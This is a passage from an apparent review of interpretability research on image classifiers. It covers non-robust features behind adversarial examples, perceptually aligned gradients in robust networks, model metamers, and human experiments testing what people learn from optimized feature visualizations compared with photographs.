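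They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. They scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

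E[min_δ y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but a small adversarial change to the image can make it misleading. Standard training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, since both reduce the loss. A network can therefore learn to rely on a pattern in the fur that people cannot see as readily as on a pair of ears, if both predict "cat" equally well.

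The main experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to classify new photographs:

1. Train a standard network on correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image, choose a new label t.
3. Change the image slightly so that the network answers t.
4. Store the altered image with the label t.
5. Train a new network on the stored images alone.
6. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

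For CIFAR-10, the change had a maximum length of 0.5, which is an average of about two of the 255 brightness steps per pixel value. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. In one version, Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels at random. In the other, they replaced each label with the next one in the list of classes, so all images of a class received the same wrong label.

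| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels moved by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising, because a network that learned from the visible objects in that training set would give every test photograph the label of the next class. On CIFAR-10, the new network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the next class's label only 16.2% of the time. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to make the changes, those figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. The changes made against the standard network must therefore have carried information about the correct classes that the changes made against the robust one did not.

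In the opposite experiment, they made a replacement for each CIFAR-10 training image by altering an unrelated training image until its activations in a robust network's last hidden layer matched those of the original. A new network trained on the replacements in the ordinary way labelled 85.4% of test photographs correctly without an attack and 48.2% under attacks of length 0.25. The same training on the original images gave 95.25% and 4.49%, so changing the images alone made the network much more robust.

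This could also explain transfer. If the fragile patterns are in the data, separately trained networks will tend to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered images with moved labels. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

A simpler calculation in the same paper shows how robust training could make gradients more recognizable. Suppose that two classes have Gaussian distributions that differ equally in two patterns, one with a variance of 1 and the other with a variance of 0.01. A standard linear classifier divides each difference by its variance, so it gives the patterns weights of 1 and 100. Its gradient points almost entirely along the second pattern, although the classes differ equally in both. Robust training replaces each variance s with

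s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where λ gets smaller as the permitted attack gets stronger. With λ = 1, the weights become about 0.38 and 0.90. The gradient now points much closer to the actual difference between the average members of the two classes, which is something a person might recognize. Tanay and Griffin had also blamed directions in which the data barely vary, but they treated a boundary that tilts along them as a result of poor training. Here those directions help the classifier, and robust training gives up some accuracy by using them less.

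### Leaks, distillation and bugs

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper, with replies from the MIT group. One concern was that the altered images might contain faint versions of visible features. When the new labels are random, visible features have no relation to the labels at first, so even a slight change towards the new class makes them informative. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this on CIFAR-10 with ten features from a robust linear classifier. A classifier that could use only these features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the randomly labelled set, compared with 10% from guessing. This is a minimum, since more complex robust features might also leak.

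The same test gave only 6.81% on the set with moved labels, where the visible features strongly indicate the wrong class and small changes cannot reverse this. Visible features therefore account for part of the 63.3% in the table, but Goh found no sign that they contribute to the 43.7%.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. Wallace trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, used it to label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 it mislabeled. A new network trained on these images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace interpreted both this result and the earlier one with altered images as distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. For example, when a network labels a horse on a green background as a frog, the error reflects an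 association between green and frogs that is often right.

The MIT group replied that this restates their own hypothesis, because a new network can learn something useful from the first one only if the first one's features are useful. Unlike Wallace's experiment, their experiment with moved labels uses labels that follow a fixed rule and contain no information about the first network's errors. Anything the new network learned about the correct classes therefore had to come from the changes to the pixels.

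In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) raised the most important objection by constructing adversarial examples that carry no useful features. An ordinary attack moves an image towards the wrong class for one network. Nakkiran's attack also kept the answer correct for ten other networks trained on the same data, so it had to exploit weaknesses that only the target network had. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 when no pixel value could change by more than 8/255.

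| Attack | Fools the target network | Also fools a new network | Accuracy of a network trained on the altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

*The last column repeats the experiment with moved labels and tests on correctly labelled photographs.*

Nakkiran's changes fooled the target network almost every time, but they rarely fooled other networks, and a new network trained on the changed images learned nothing useful about the correct classes. Nakkiran also built a problem whose data contain no fragile patterns. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can solve this problem and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a ResNet-18 trained until it memorized the wrong labels gave a different answer for nearly every test image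 after a change of 0.01 per pixel.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They had claimed that some come from useful features, so fixing bugs would not remove them all. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples lose both their ability to transfer between models and their useful information, as their own account would predict. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still distinguishes bugs from useful features, and calls examples "adversarial bugs" when they exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

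The definition of a non-robust feature has held up less well than the experiments. Nakkiran considered it empty because every dataset has non-robust features under it. Goh pointed out that combining a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one produces a feature that meets the definition. The MIT group accepted that their theory allows such combinations but argued that they cannot explain the results, because an attack would flip only the useless part, and a network trained on the altered images would then learn the wrong classes.

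It is also unclear how different these features are from the ones people use. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and not to unrelated quirks of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that accuracy on one task is not enough to show that non-robust features are as useful as those in natural images. A network should also be able to learn good general representations from them alone, and the paper concludes that it cannot. Some researchers, including Gorton and Lewis, see interference between features in superposition as a rival explanation for much of the vulnerability.

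### Which picture describes the network

Ilyas and colleagues concluded from their results that, in feature visualization, priors intended to make explanations readable "actually hide features that are 'meaningful' and predictive to standard models". If that is right, a noisy optimized image may describe a standard network more faithfully than a clean image does. The experiment with moved labels shows that patterns of this sort occur in real photographs, at least in part, and that networks can classify by them, although Olah and colleagues had set the noise aside as unlike anything in real life.

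Another comment in the *Distill* discussion supports this. Hendrycks and Gilmer trained networks on only the high-frequency part of images, which looks meaningless to people, and the networks still learned to classify. Total variation penalties, blurring and preconditioning suppress these same frequencies.

An unregularized image probably mixes useful patterns from the data with patterns that have other causes. Nakkiran's results show that a search can also exploit weaknesses peculiar to one network, and skipped filter positions and pooling may add noise of their own. A viewer cannot separate these by eye, but Nakkiran's method suggests testing a pattern on separately trained networks. A pattern that also raises the class score in those networks probably reflects something in the data, while one that works on only one network is more likely to be a bug. Ilyas and colleagues studied small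 changes to photographs, but activation maximization goes much further from the data, where the share of useful patterns could be different.

The robust network's clean pictures are good evidence about that network, but they are a limited guide to the standard one, because the robust network has learned to do without some of the features that the standard one uses. On the 1000 ImageNet classes, Engstrom and colleagues' robust network was 18 percentage points less accurate than the standard one. The necks and beaks that Satkiewicz and colleagues drew out of standard networks in 2025 suggest that the two kinds of network share many visible features. But a robust copy of a deployed standard classifier cannot show how the original uses the patterns that the copy was trained to ignore.

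### How general the link is

The pictures would be less interesting if they were a peculiarity of one training method. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, looked for a reason to expect the link more generally. For a classifier that decides between two classes by the sign of a weighted sum z·x, the gradient is z, and the smallest change that reaches the boundary has length

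|z·x| / ||z||

This is the length of the image multiplied by the cosine of its angle to the gradient, ignoring the sign. Etmann and colleagues call the same quantity the alignment between the image and its saliency map. In this simple case, robustness and alignment are equal, so an image can be far from the boundary only if the gradient looks something like it. For a deep network, they proved only an upper limit on an approximate measure of robustness. This limit is the alignment plus terms that depend on the network's constants and on how the gradients of different classes diverge.

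They tested this by penalizing the squared length of the loss gradient instead of using adversarial training, and varied the penalty to get networks of different robustness. The median alignment rose with the median robustness on both ImageNet and MNIST, but on MNIST it then levelled off. The relationship was stronger in networks that behaved more linearly.

Alignment is only a rough stand-in for what a person can interpret, as Etmann and colleagues acknowledge. Black pixels in MNIST have the value zero, so they contribute nothing to the product z·x, even if the network uses the absence of ink there as evidence. Alignment also depends on how the program represents colours and brightness. A gradient that merely copied a photograph of a dog would have perfect alignment but would not show which features make it a picture of a dog.

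Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tried another defence, randomized smoothing. A smoothed network's answer for an image is the average of an ordinary network's answers for many noisy copies of it:

f̂(x) = E[f(x + n)]

Here n is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Averaging makes it possible to prove that the answer stays the same within some distance of the image. Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet photographs and estimated each gradient from 20 noisy copies. Changes of length 40 gave photographs visible features of the target class, as they do with adversarially trained networks.

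The noise level σ affected how coherent the pictures were. With small σ, the search scattered features of the class across the image, while with large σ it tended to produce a single object. This bears on the old dispute over whether fragments in optimized images come from the network or from the search, since the difference here came from a property of the classifier. Some images still lacked overall structure. For example, one solar dish was made of several overlapping dishes.

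But smoothing also makes it harder to distinguish a robust network from an image prior. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of an image weakens patterns that depend on exact pixel values, much as jitter weakens patterns that depend on exact positions. One could describe the same calculation as an ordinary search on the smoothed network or as a regularized search on the underlying network. The resulting image accurately shows what the smoothed network responds to, but the averaging has weakened some of the patterns that the underlying network responds to.

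*Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) reports that robust networks also have gradients that match human perception when they label every pixel of an image instead of the image as a whole. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the reverse in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* by training classifiers directly to have such gradients. These classifiers became considerably more robust, and those with better aligned gradients were more robust.

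More robustness does not always make the gradients more recognizable, however. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared networks' gradients with the direction in which an image becomes more probable as a natural image. On CIFAR-10, the similarity increased with robustness up to an intermediate level and then fell, under all three training methods tested. Excessively robust networks trained on small ImageNet images also became less accurate, and their gradients less similar to that direction. The paper attributes recognizable gradients to a kind of robustness in which the network ignores changes that lead away from natural images but still responds to changes that lead from one natural image to another. A network that ignores too much also stops responding to changes between natural images.

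Robustness may explain some differences between standard networks. Style transfer repaints a photograph in the style of another image by matching activations in a network's layers. It works well with VGG and AlexNet but fails with a standard ResNet. The MIT group measured how far a small change to an image can move a layer's activations, relative to the usual distance between two images' activations. By this measure, the first few layers of VGG and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of an adversarially trained ResNet. Style transfer worked with these robust layers but failed with only the later, less robust layers of VGG or AlexNet. This suggests that older networks were easier to visualize partly because of their design, and that some layers of a network can be easier to interpret than others.

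### Model metamers

Engstrom and colleagues also tested robust networks by inversion, the method that Mahendran and Vedaldi had used with total variation. They started from one photograph, x₁, and looked for a change that would give it the same last-layer activations as a different photograph, x₂. With a standard network, the changed image usually still looked like x₁, although its activations were nearly those for x₂. With a robust network, the changed image looked like x₂, even when x₂ belonged to a class missing from the training data. When the researchers limited the length of the change, the robust network's activations came close to the target only after the limit had grown far beyond the one used in training, so robust training also affects how the network responds to changes much larger than those it covers.

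Different images or sounds that produce the same activations in a model are called metamers, after colours that look identical but consist of different mixtures of light. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) asked people to recognize model metamers. Those made from the late layers of standard models were often completely unrecognizable. Adversarial training made them more recognizable, but a gap between people and models remained. A model's vulnerability to adversarial examples did not fully predict how recognizable its metamers were.

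They found that people tended to recognize a model's metamers when other models could recognize them too. When people failed, the other models often failed as well, which suggests that each network ignores some differences that other networks detect. By contrast, separately trained networks share the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described. Either cause can make an optimized image unrecognizable, and comparing networks is a better way to identify the cause than looking at the image.

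## Tests of what a viewer can learn from optimized images, 2019 to 2026

For a long time, researchers mostly judged for themselves what an optimized image showed. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that people could not recognize their fooling images, and visualization researchers thought their own pictures helped people understand a network. From 2019, experiments with outside participants tested both judgements.

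### Guessing the network's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight online experiments to test whether people can guess the labels that networks give to adversarial and fooling images. Seven experiments recruited 200 people each, and one recruited 400. In most of the experiments, participants read that a machine had named what it saw in the pictures, sometimes with surprising answers, and that they should guess the machine's answer.

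Zhou and Firestone ran four experiments with 48 of the evolved CPPN patterns that had fooled AlexNet in 2014. In the first and simplest, participants saw each pattern with AlexNet's label and a random one of the other 47 labels. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A viewer could do this from colour alone, by choosing "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob, so the second experiment replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". The third offered all 48 labels at once. In the fourth, another group saw the same 48 labels but was asked only "What is this?"

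For the evolved static, participants saw eight images together and picked the one that best matched a label such as "robin", with five photographs of robins for comparison. The remaining experiments used handwritten digits with visibly altered pixels, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with an altered surface.

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance, which ranged from 81% to 98%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often the average participant agreed with the network.

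| Images | Options | Chance | Average agreement | Participants above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns | Network's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
| Evolved patterns | Network's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| Evolved patterns | 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| Evolved patterns | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
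| Evolved static | Eight images for one label | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
| Altered digits | Nine digits | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | Network's label or a random one | 50% | 73.5% | 87% |
| Altered 3D objects | Network's label or a random one | 50% | 59.6% | 83% |

The last two columns differ so much because of how Zhou and Firestone counted participants. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone guessing at random will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches, plus half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that this method would count about 45% of participants even if they were all guessing at random. In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants matched the network on half of the images.

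The original count is a reasonable test of whether people agree with the network at all, and they do, since the 10% agreement rate is almost five times chance. But it is a poor measure of how much they agree. Agreement also differed greatly between images, so the average is an incomplete summary. The pattern labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chain-link fence, and people chose that label. For 21 of the 48 patterns, by Dujmović and colleagues' count, agreement was no better than chance. For about three quarters of the 48, the most popular human answer was not AlexNet's.

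### Choosing a label and recognizing an object

A person can pick the right label from a list without recognizing anything. Suppose a viewer can always narrow the 48 labels down to ten that fit the colours and shapes in the picture, and the network's label is always among them. If the viewer then guesses at random from those ten, the viewer will match the network's label 10% of the time, which is about the rate in the experiments.

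Dujmović and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the alternatives to the network's label. They showed 200 people ten of the evolved patterns, with four labels for each. Half of the participants saw the network's label with three random ones, and chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. For the other half, the researchers picked three alternatives that shared a visible feature with the pattern. For a glowing orange curve that the network called "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". This group chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance.

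The task is easy with random labels and hard with hand-picked rivals, so neither figure alone measures how much people can see in the patterns. But the network had all 1000 labels available, including the rivals, and gave its own label more than 99% confidence. Zhou and Firestone fairly point out that a softmax turns a modest lead into near certainty, and could do the same to the votes of a group of people. That would help to reconcile people and network if people modestly preferred the network's label, but they had almost no preference for it when the rivals were well chosen.

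The choice of image affected people's agreement with the network just as much. Nguyen and colleagues had published several evolved images for each class. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of five images looked most and least like the class. New participants then labeled the images from each group, choosing between the network's label and random alternatives. They agreed with the network well above chance on the images that looked most like their class and below chance on those that looked least like it, although the network was equally confident about both. A reader who sees only the optimized image that looks most like a penguin will get a misleading idea of what the network classifies as a penguin.

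People did worst with static. Dujmović and colleagues made new static images by following the gradient and asked 200 people which of three images matched a label. The answers were at chance for both AlexNet and ResNet-18, and people did not match any single image significantly more often than chance. People had done better with the eight static images from 2014, perhaps because some of them have a faint object-like shape near the centre, which Zhou and Firestone noticed on close inspection. People were also at chance with evolved static that had fooled a digit classifier. So at least some images that networks label with near certainty seem as meaningless to people as Nguyen and colleagues claimed, though many of the CPPN patterns are not.

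Another experiment used 20 evolved patterns that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. These patterns were no easier for people. When the alternatives were well chosen, participants agreed with the network less often than they would have by chance, although two networks agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. Dujmović had first removed any images that were good pictures of their class, which must have lowered the human score. Even so, the result fits Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which networks share useful patterns that people do not use.

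In all thirteen experiments, people chose from a set of options. Zhou and Firestone think it unlikely that their participants recognized most of the images or could have named them without a list. They distinguish between looking *like* a thing and looking *to be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier that must choose one of 1000 labels cannot make this distinction in its answers, and neither could the participants. People could often see something in the picture that fitted the label, which supports the 2014 suggestion that many fooling images contain discriminative features. The experiments are not evidence that the image matches a picture of the object inside the network.

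### Small changes to photographs

Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could decipher nearly invisible adversarial changes, but did not test any. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested them. In its first experiment, 38 people saw altered photographs very briefly and chose between the true class and the class that the change was meant to suggest. They made more errors than when the same change was applied upside down. But the change was fairly large, at up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps per pixel value, and may have covered up details that the viewers needed.

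The later experiments avoided this problem by showing two altered copies of one photograph for as long as the viewer liked. For example, both copies might show an omelette, one altered to make networks classify it as a cat and the other as a truck. Participants picked the copy that looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials and more like a truck in others. If people were choosing the clearer or the more distorted copy, their choice would not depend on which category they were asked about.

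The changes slightly affected people's choices. With changes of at most 2 brightness steps, the nearly 400 participants chose the copy that the networks would choose on 52% of trials. The same figure would also result if people guessed on 96% of trials and followed the change on the other 4%. A network not used to make the changes chose that copy 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with the size of the change, up to 16 steps, and appeared for every pair of classes tested.

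People are therefore somewhat sensitive to the patterns that fool networks, and part of the reason seems to be that some changes follow the edges of objects. When Veerabadran and colleagues let people choose between changes made with two kinds of network, participants preferred those made with a transformer, which contained more visible edges. But people still named the altered photographs correctly nearly every time when they saw them one at a time. A slight preference between two pictures of omelettes does not mean that people see a cat in either one, or that they can interpret a noisy optimized image.

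### Photographs against optimized images

If feature visualization explains a unit, it should help people predict how the unit will respond to images they have not seen. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this with channels of GoogLeNet and the method that Olah and colleagues had published in 2017. Each trial went as follows:

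1. The participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it as little as possible.
2. Two new photographs appear, one from each end of the unit's range.
3. The participant chooses the one that activates the unit more.

In one condition, the explanatory images were optimized. In another, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline, they were photographs from ImageNet.

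With ten participants, accuracy was 82 ± 4% for optimized images and 92 ± 2% for photographs (the ranges are two standard errors). Without explanatory images, accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance. Participants were also faster and more confident with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people found a larger gap, 72 ± 4% against 91 ± 3%. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Units that researchers had picked because their visualizations looked clear gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones, so hand-picking seems to matter less here than critics had feared.

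Participants clearly learned something from optimized images, but surprisingly they learned more from strongly activating photographs, which take much less work to obtain. One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs, since two strongly activating photographs may share a background or a general look that has nothing to do with the unit. Borowski and colleagues reply that the test reflects what people want to know, which is how units behave on natural images. That is a good answer if the goal is prediction, but it is less convincing as a reply to Olah and colleagues, who had recommended optimization as a way to isolate causes.

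### Predicting what happens when part of a photograph disappears

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim about causes. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eyes and not to the whole head should be able to tell which square reduces the activation more.

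In all, 323 people took part online. Each saw only one type of explanatory image:

| Explanatory images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Nine optimized images | 67 ± 4% |
| Photographs, or photographs mixed with optimized images, or photographs blurred except for the decisive part | between 66 ± 3% and 67 ± 5% |

*Chance is 50%.*

Every kind of image helped a little, but optimized images helped no more than the others. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher, so a lack of effort or expertise cannot be the main reason for the low scores. Simple rules that ignore the unit did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy whose main object remained visible scored 63%, as did always choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied area.

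The squares were all the same size, so many must have covered more or less than the feature in question. A finer test might detect an advantage that this one missed. But if optimized images isolate causes and photographs do not, we would expect at least some difference between them in a task about causes. Zimmermann and colleagues found no evidence of one.

### Newer networks and harder choices

These results came from one network. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task from 2020 with nine networks, including transformers, the modern convolutional network ConvNeXt, networks trained on images with captions, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 responses passed their checks for careful work.

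Photographs helped people more than optimized images did for all nine networks. With photographs, people scored about 80% for each network, and neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the units easier to understand. ConvNeXt and the transformer trained on ImageNet did worse than GoogLeNet, a design from 2014. Part of GoogLeNet's lead with optimized images may come from the method, which researchers had mostly tuned on that network. The 2023 study chose two important settings automatically for each network to make the comparison fairer, but could not revisit every choice.

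Robust networks yield clearer optimized images, and viewers learned significantly more about the units from the robust ResNet-50's images than from those of the standard ResNet-50. They still learned far more from photographs.

All these figures come from an easy task, in which viewers chose between photographs from the two extremes of a unit's range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also used slightly less extreme photographs for the standard ResNet-50 and one of the networks trained with captions, taking the strongly activating photograph from the 99th percentile instead of the top. Accuracy fell close to chance when viewers had learned from optimized images, and it also fell sharply when they had learned from photographs. Viewers had mostly learned from either kind of image to recognize what produces a unit's strongest responses, and nearly all of a unit's responses are weaker than these.

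Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) exposed another weakness of the task with a control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which show almost nothing about what the unit responds to. Participants should have scored at chance, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a transformer, presumably because they could still rule out whichever photograph resembled the weakly activating examples. Elimination therefore inflates scores by different amounts for different networks. In 2023 the ResNet-50 had beaten the transformer by 83% to 80%, but the transformer comes out ahead when the scores are measured from these new baselines.

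Elimination does not entirely explain why photographs worked better than optimized images. Borowski and colleagues had included a condition with a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, and photographs still did better, by 73 ± 4% to 64 ± 5%.

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-way choice with tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. Participants either clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected a feature to appear, or described the feature in their own words. The study covered six transformers, with 377 participants after exclusions, and tested directions in activation space instead of single units. On a scale where 50 is chance, the clicks scored between 71 and 86, so people can learn a good deal about some features. But participants saw an optimized image, nine photographs and nine heatmaps together, so the study does not show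 how much the optimized image contributed.

Participants' feeling of understanding was a poor guide to how well they understood. They were most confident when describing the features of a network called DINOv2, but that network ranked last for clicks and for agreement between different people's descriptions.

Better visualization methods may narrow the gap. *Sparks of Explainability* reports a version of the two-way task with 174 people and three networks, in which the choice of visualization method significantly affected scores. In a study reported in *VITAL*, 58 people rated how well pictures matched a word or a set of photographs, and also described pictures freely. Their descriptions were clearly closer to the intended content for pictures made with the paper's own method than for those made with competing methods. But that method uses real photographs as a guide, so one would expect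 its pictures to be easier to name, which is useful only if the names help someone predict the network's behavior.

Many researchers have meanwhile settled for photographs instead of optimized images. According to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), vision researchers commonly illustrate a feature with only the image that activates it most.

### Whether optimized images and photographs excite the same units

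The human experiments measure how much people learn from optimized images, but they don't explain why people learn less from them than from photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) looked for a reason inside the network. They reasoned that if an optimized image for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognize cats in photographs, it should activate much the same units as those photographs in the layers before the last. For example, a network that responds to paws and whiskers in a photograph should also respond to them in the visualization.

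They tested this on GoogLeNet, with the 2017 visualization method and the class units in the last layer. For every layer, they compared the activations for two images with a rank correlation, which is high if the units that respond strongly to one image also respond strongly to the other. They made three comparisons:

- s_same: two photographs of the same class
- s_diff: two photographs of different classes
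- s_opt: a photograph and an optimized image of the same class

They then put the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

similarity = (s_opt − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

The similarity is 1 if the optimized cat resembles a photograph of a cat as closely as another photograph of a cat does, and 0 if it resembles the photograph no more than a picture of an aeroplane does. Suppose that in some layer the correlation is 0.5 between two cats, 0.3 between a cat and an aeroplane, and 0.32 between a cat and the optimized cat. The similarity is then only 0.1, although the raw correlation of 0.32 may not look much worse than 0.5.

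The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers and rose only in the last third. Other measures of correlation showed the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimized image may differ from photographs in simple features such as colours and edges. But the similarity stayed low even in layers that Olah and colleagues had described as responding to complex patterns and parts of objects, where a good optimized image of a cat should have something in common with photographs of cats. The rise in the last third is weak evidence for the method, because the search works directly on the last layer, where any successful optimized image must come to resemble the class.

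The researchers concluded that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. The test supports a slightly narrower claim, because it compares all the units in a layer. Two photographs of cats both have backgrounds, natural lighting and ordinary colours, while an optimized image has none of these and usually repeats its fragments across the whole picture. It could therefore activate the units that matter most for "cat" and still get a low similarity score because thousands of other units respond differently. A line drawing of a cat might score badly for the same reason. Restricting the test to the units that contribute most to the class score would help to settle this.

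Still, the result fits the evidence from static and model metamers that very different activations in early layers can lead to the same answer. It also gives a plausible reason why photographs helped people more than optimized images did, since the network processes the two differently in most of its layers.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it to make its visualizations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

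### What the highest point of a function reveals

In the last part of the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues ask what a viewer could learn in principle from an optimized image. Let f(x) be a unit's activation for an image x, with activations and pixel values both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perfect feature visualization would provide the image x_max with the highest activation, f_max, and the image x_min with the lowest, f_min. Geirhos and colleagues count this as understanding the unit only if it helps to predict f(x) for some other image x.

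There is always a trivial prediction, the value halfway between f_min and f_max. It can never be wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

The first theorem is that no method of reading the visualization can guarantee anything better, even for someone who knows that f is a neural network trained in the ordinary way. For any such f, there is another network with exactly the same x_max, x_min, f_max and f_min for which the method is wrong by at least this amount on some image. The second theorem is that no method can even guarantee a correct answer about whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

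A case with only two pixels shows the problem. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

for some w between 0 and 1. Whatever w is, the activation is highest when both pixels are white (1, 1) and lowest when both are black (0, 0), and the two activations are 1 and 0. The visualization is therefore identical for w = 0.01 and w = 0.99. But for the image (1, 0), the activation is w, so it is almost nothing in one case and almost the maximum in the other. The picture shows that the unit likes both pixels white and gives no hint of which one matters.

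For a linear function, the image that maximizes the output under the norm limit Erhan and colleagues used in 2009 would reveal the weights, as it does for first-layer filters. This doesn't hold for non-linear functions, because two of them can agree at their highest and lowest points and differ almost everywhere else, whichever limit is used.

The theorems leave a few exceptions. Visualization is reliable if the function is constant, or if it is linear and the image has a single pixel. A viewer can also use it to work out whether f(x) is closer to the function's maximum or minimum if f is known to change slowly, meaning that its Lipschitz constant is small. The bounds calculated for AlexNet are much too large for this.

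The theorems rule out a guarantee that viewers can predict a unit's behavior from optimized images. They allow f to behave as badly as possible on any image, including static that no one will ever show the network. Trained networks are not chosen to mislead viewers, and viewers know a lot about photographs that the theorems leave out. Borowski and colleagues' participants got 82% right when they saw only images optimized for a unit's highest and lowest activation, so the images do carry information in practice. We have to test viewers' predictions to learn this, because nothing in an image shows whether its unit is well behaved.

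### Visualizations as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualization can accept most of this. Borowski and colleagues describe an approach in which researchers study a network as a natural scientist studies an organism. They examine it at length, make claims about it, and keep each claim until an observation refutes it. Researchers can then get ideas from an optimized image even if it doesn't resemble a photograph or determine the whole function, as long as they check those ideas in another way. Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise using visualizations to explore a network, not to confirm a conclusion, and always looking at photographs from a dataset as well.

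Concept probes are simple linear classifiers that use the activations in one layer to predict whether an image contains, say, a horse. Researchers often take a probe's accuracy as proof that it has found the network's direction for "horse". In *Probing the Probes* (2025), Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke tested this for 148 concepts in a ResNet-50. For each concept, they collected images that lacked it but that its probe had wrongly accepted, and trained a second probe to recognize those images. The second probes were trained without any examples of their concept, yet they identified it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. Evidently, much of what the ordinary probes had learned to detect was things that tend to appear alongside their concepts.

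Accuracy alone could not show what different kinds of probe respond to, so the researchers used feature visualization and other methods to find out. They then measured these responses, for example by checking whether a probe responds to the part of the image that contains the object. The visualizations suggested what might be wrong, but the conclusions are based on the measurements.

This is a good defence of using optimized images, but it does not show that they are a better source of ideas than photographs. In the 2021 experiment with covered photographs, people who saw both kinds of image did no better than people who saw only photographs. However, averages over randomly chosen units can miss the cases where an optimized image is most useful, such as Yosinski and colleagues' discovery that a dog-face channel also responds to flowers. None of these studies measured this kind of benefit.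 That would require giving optimized images to one group of researchers and photographs to another, then counting how many of each group's hypotheses pass a test.

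## Superposition as a possible common cause, 2022 to 2026

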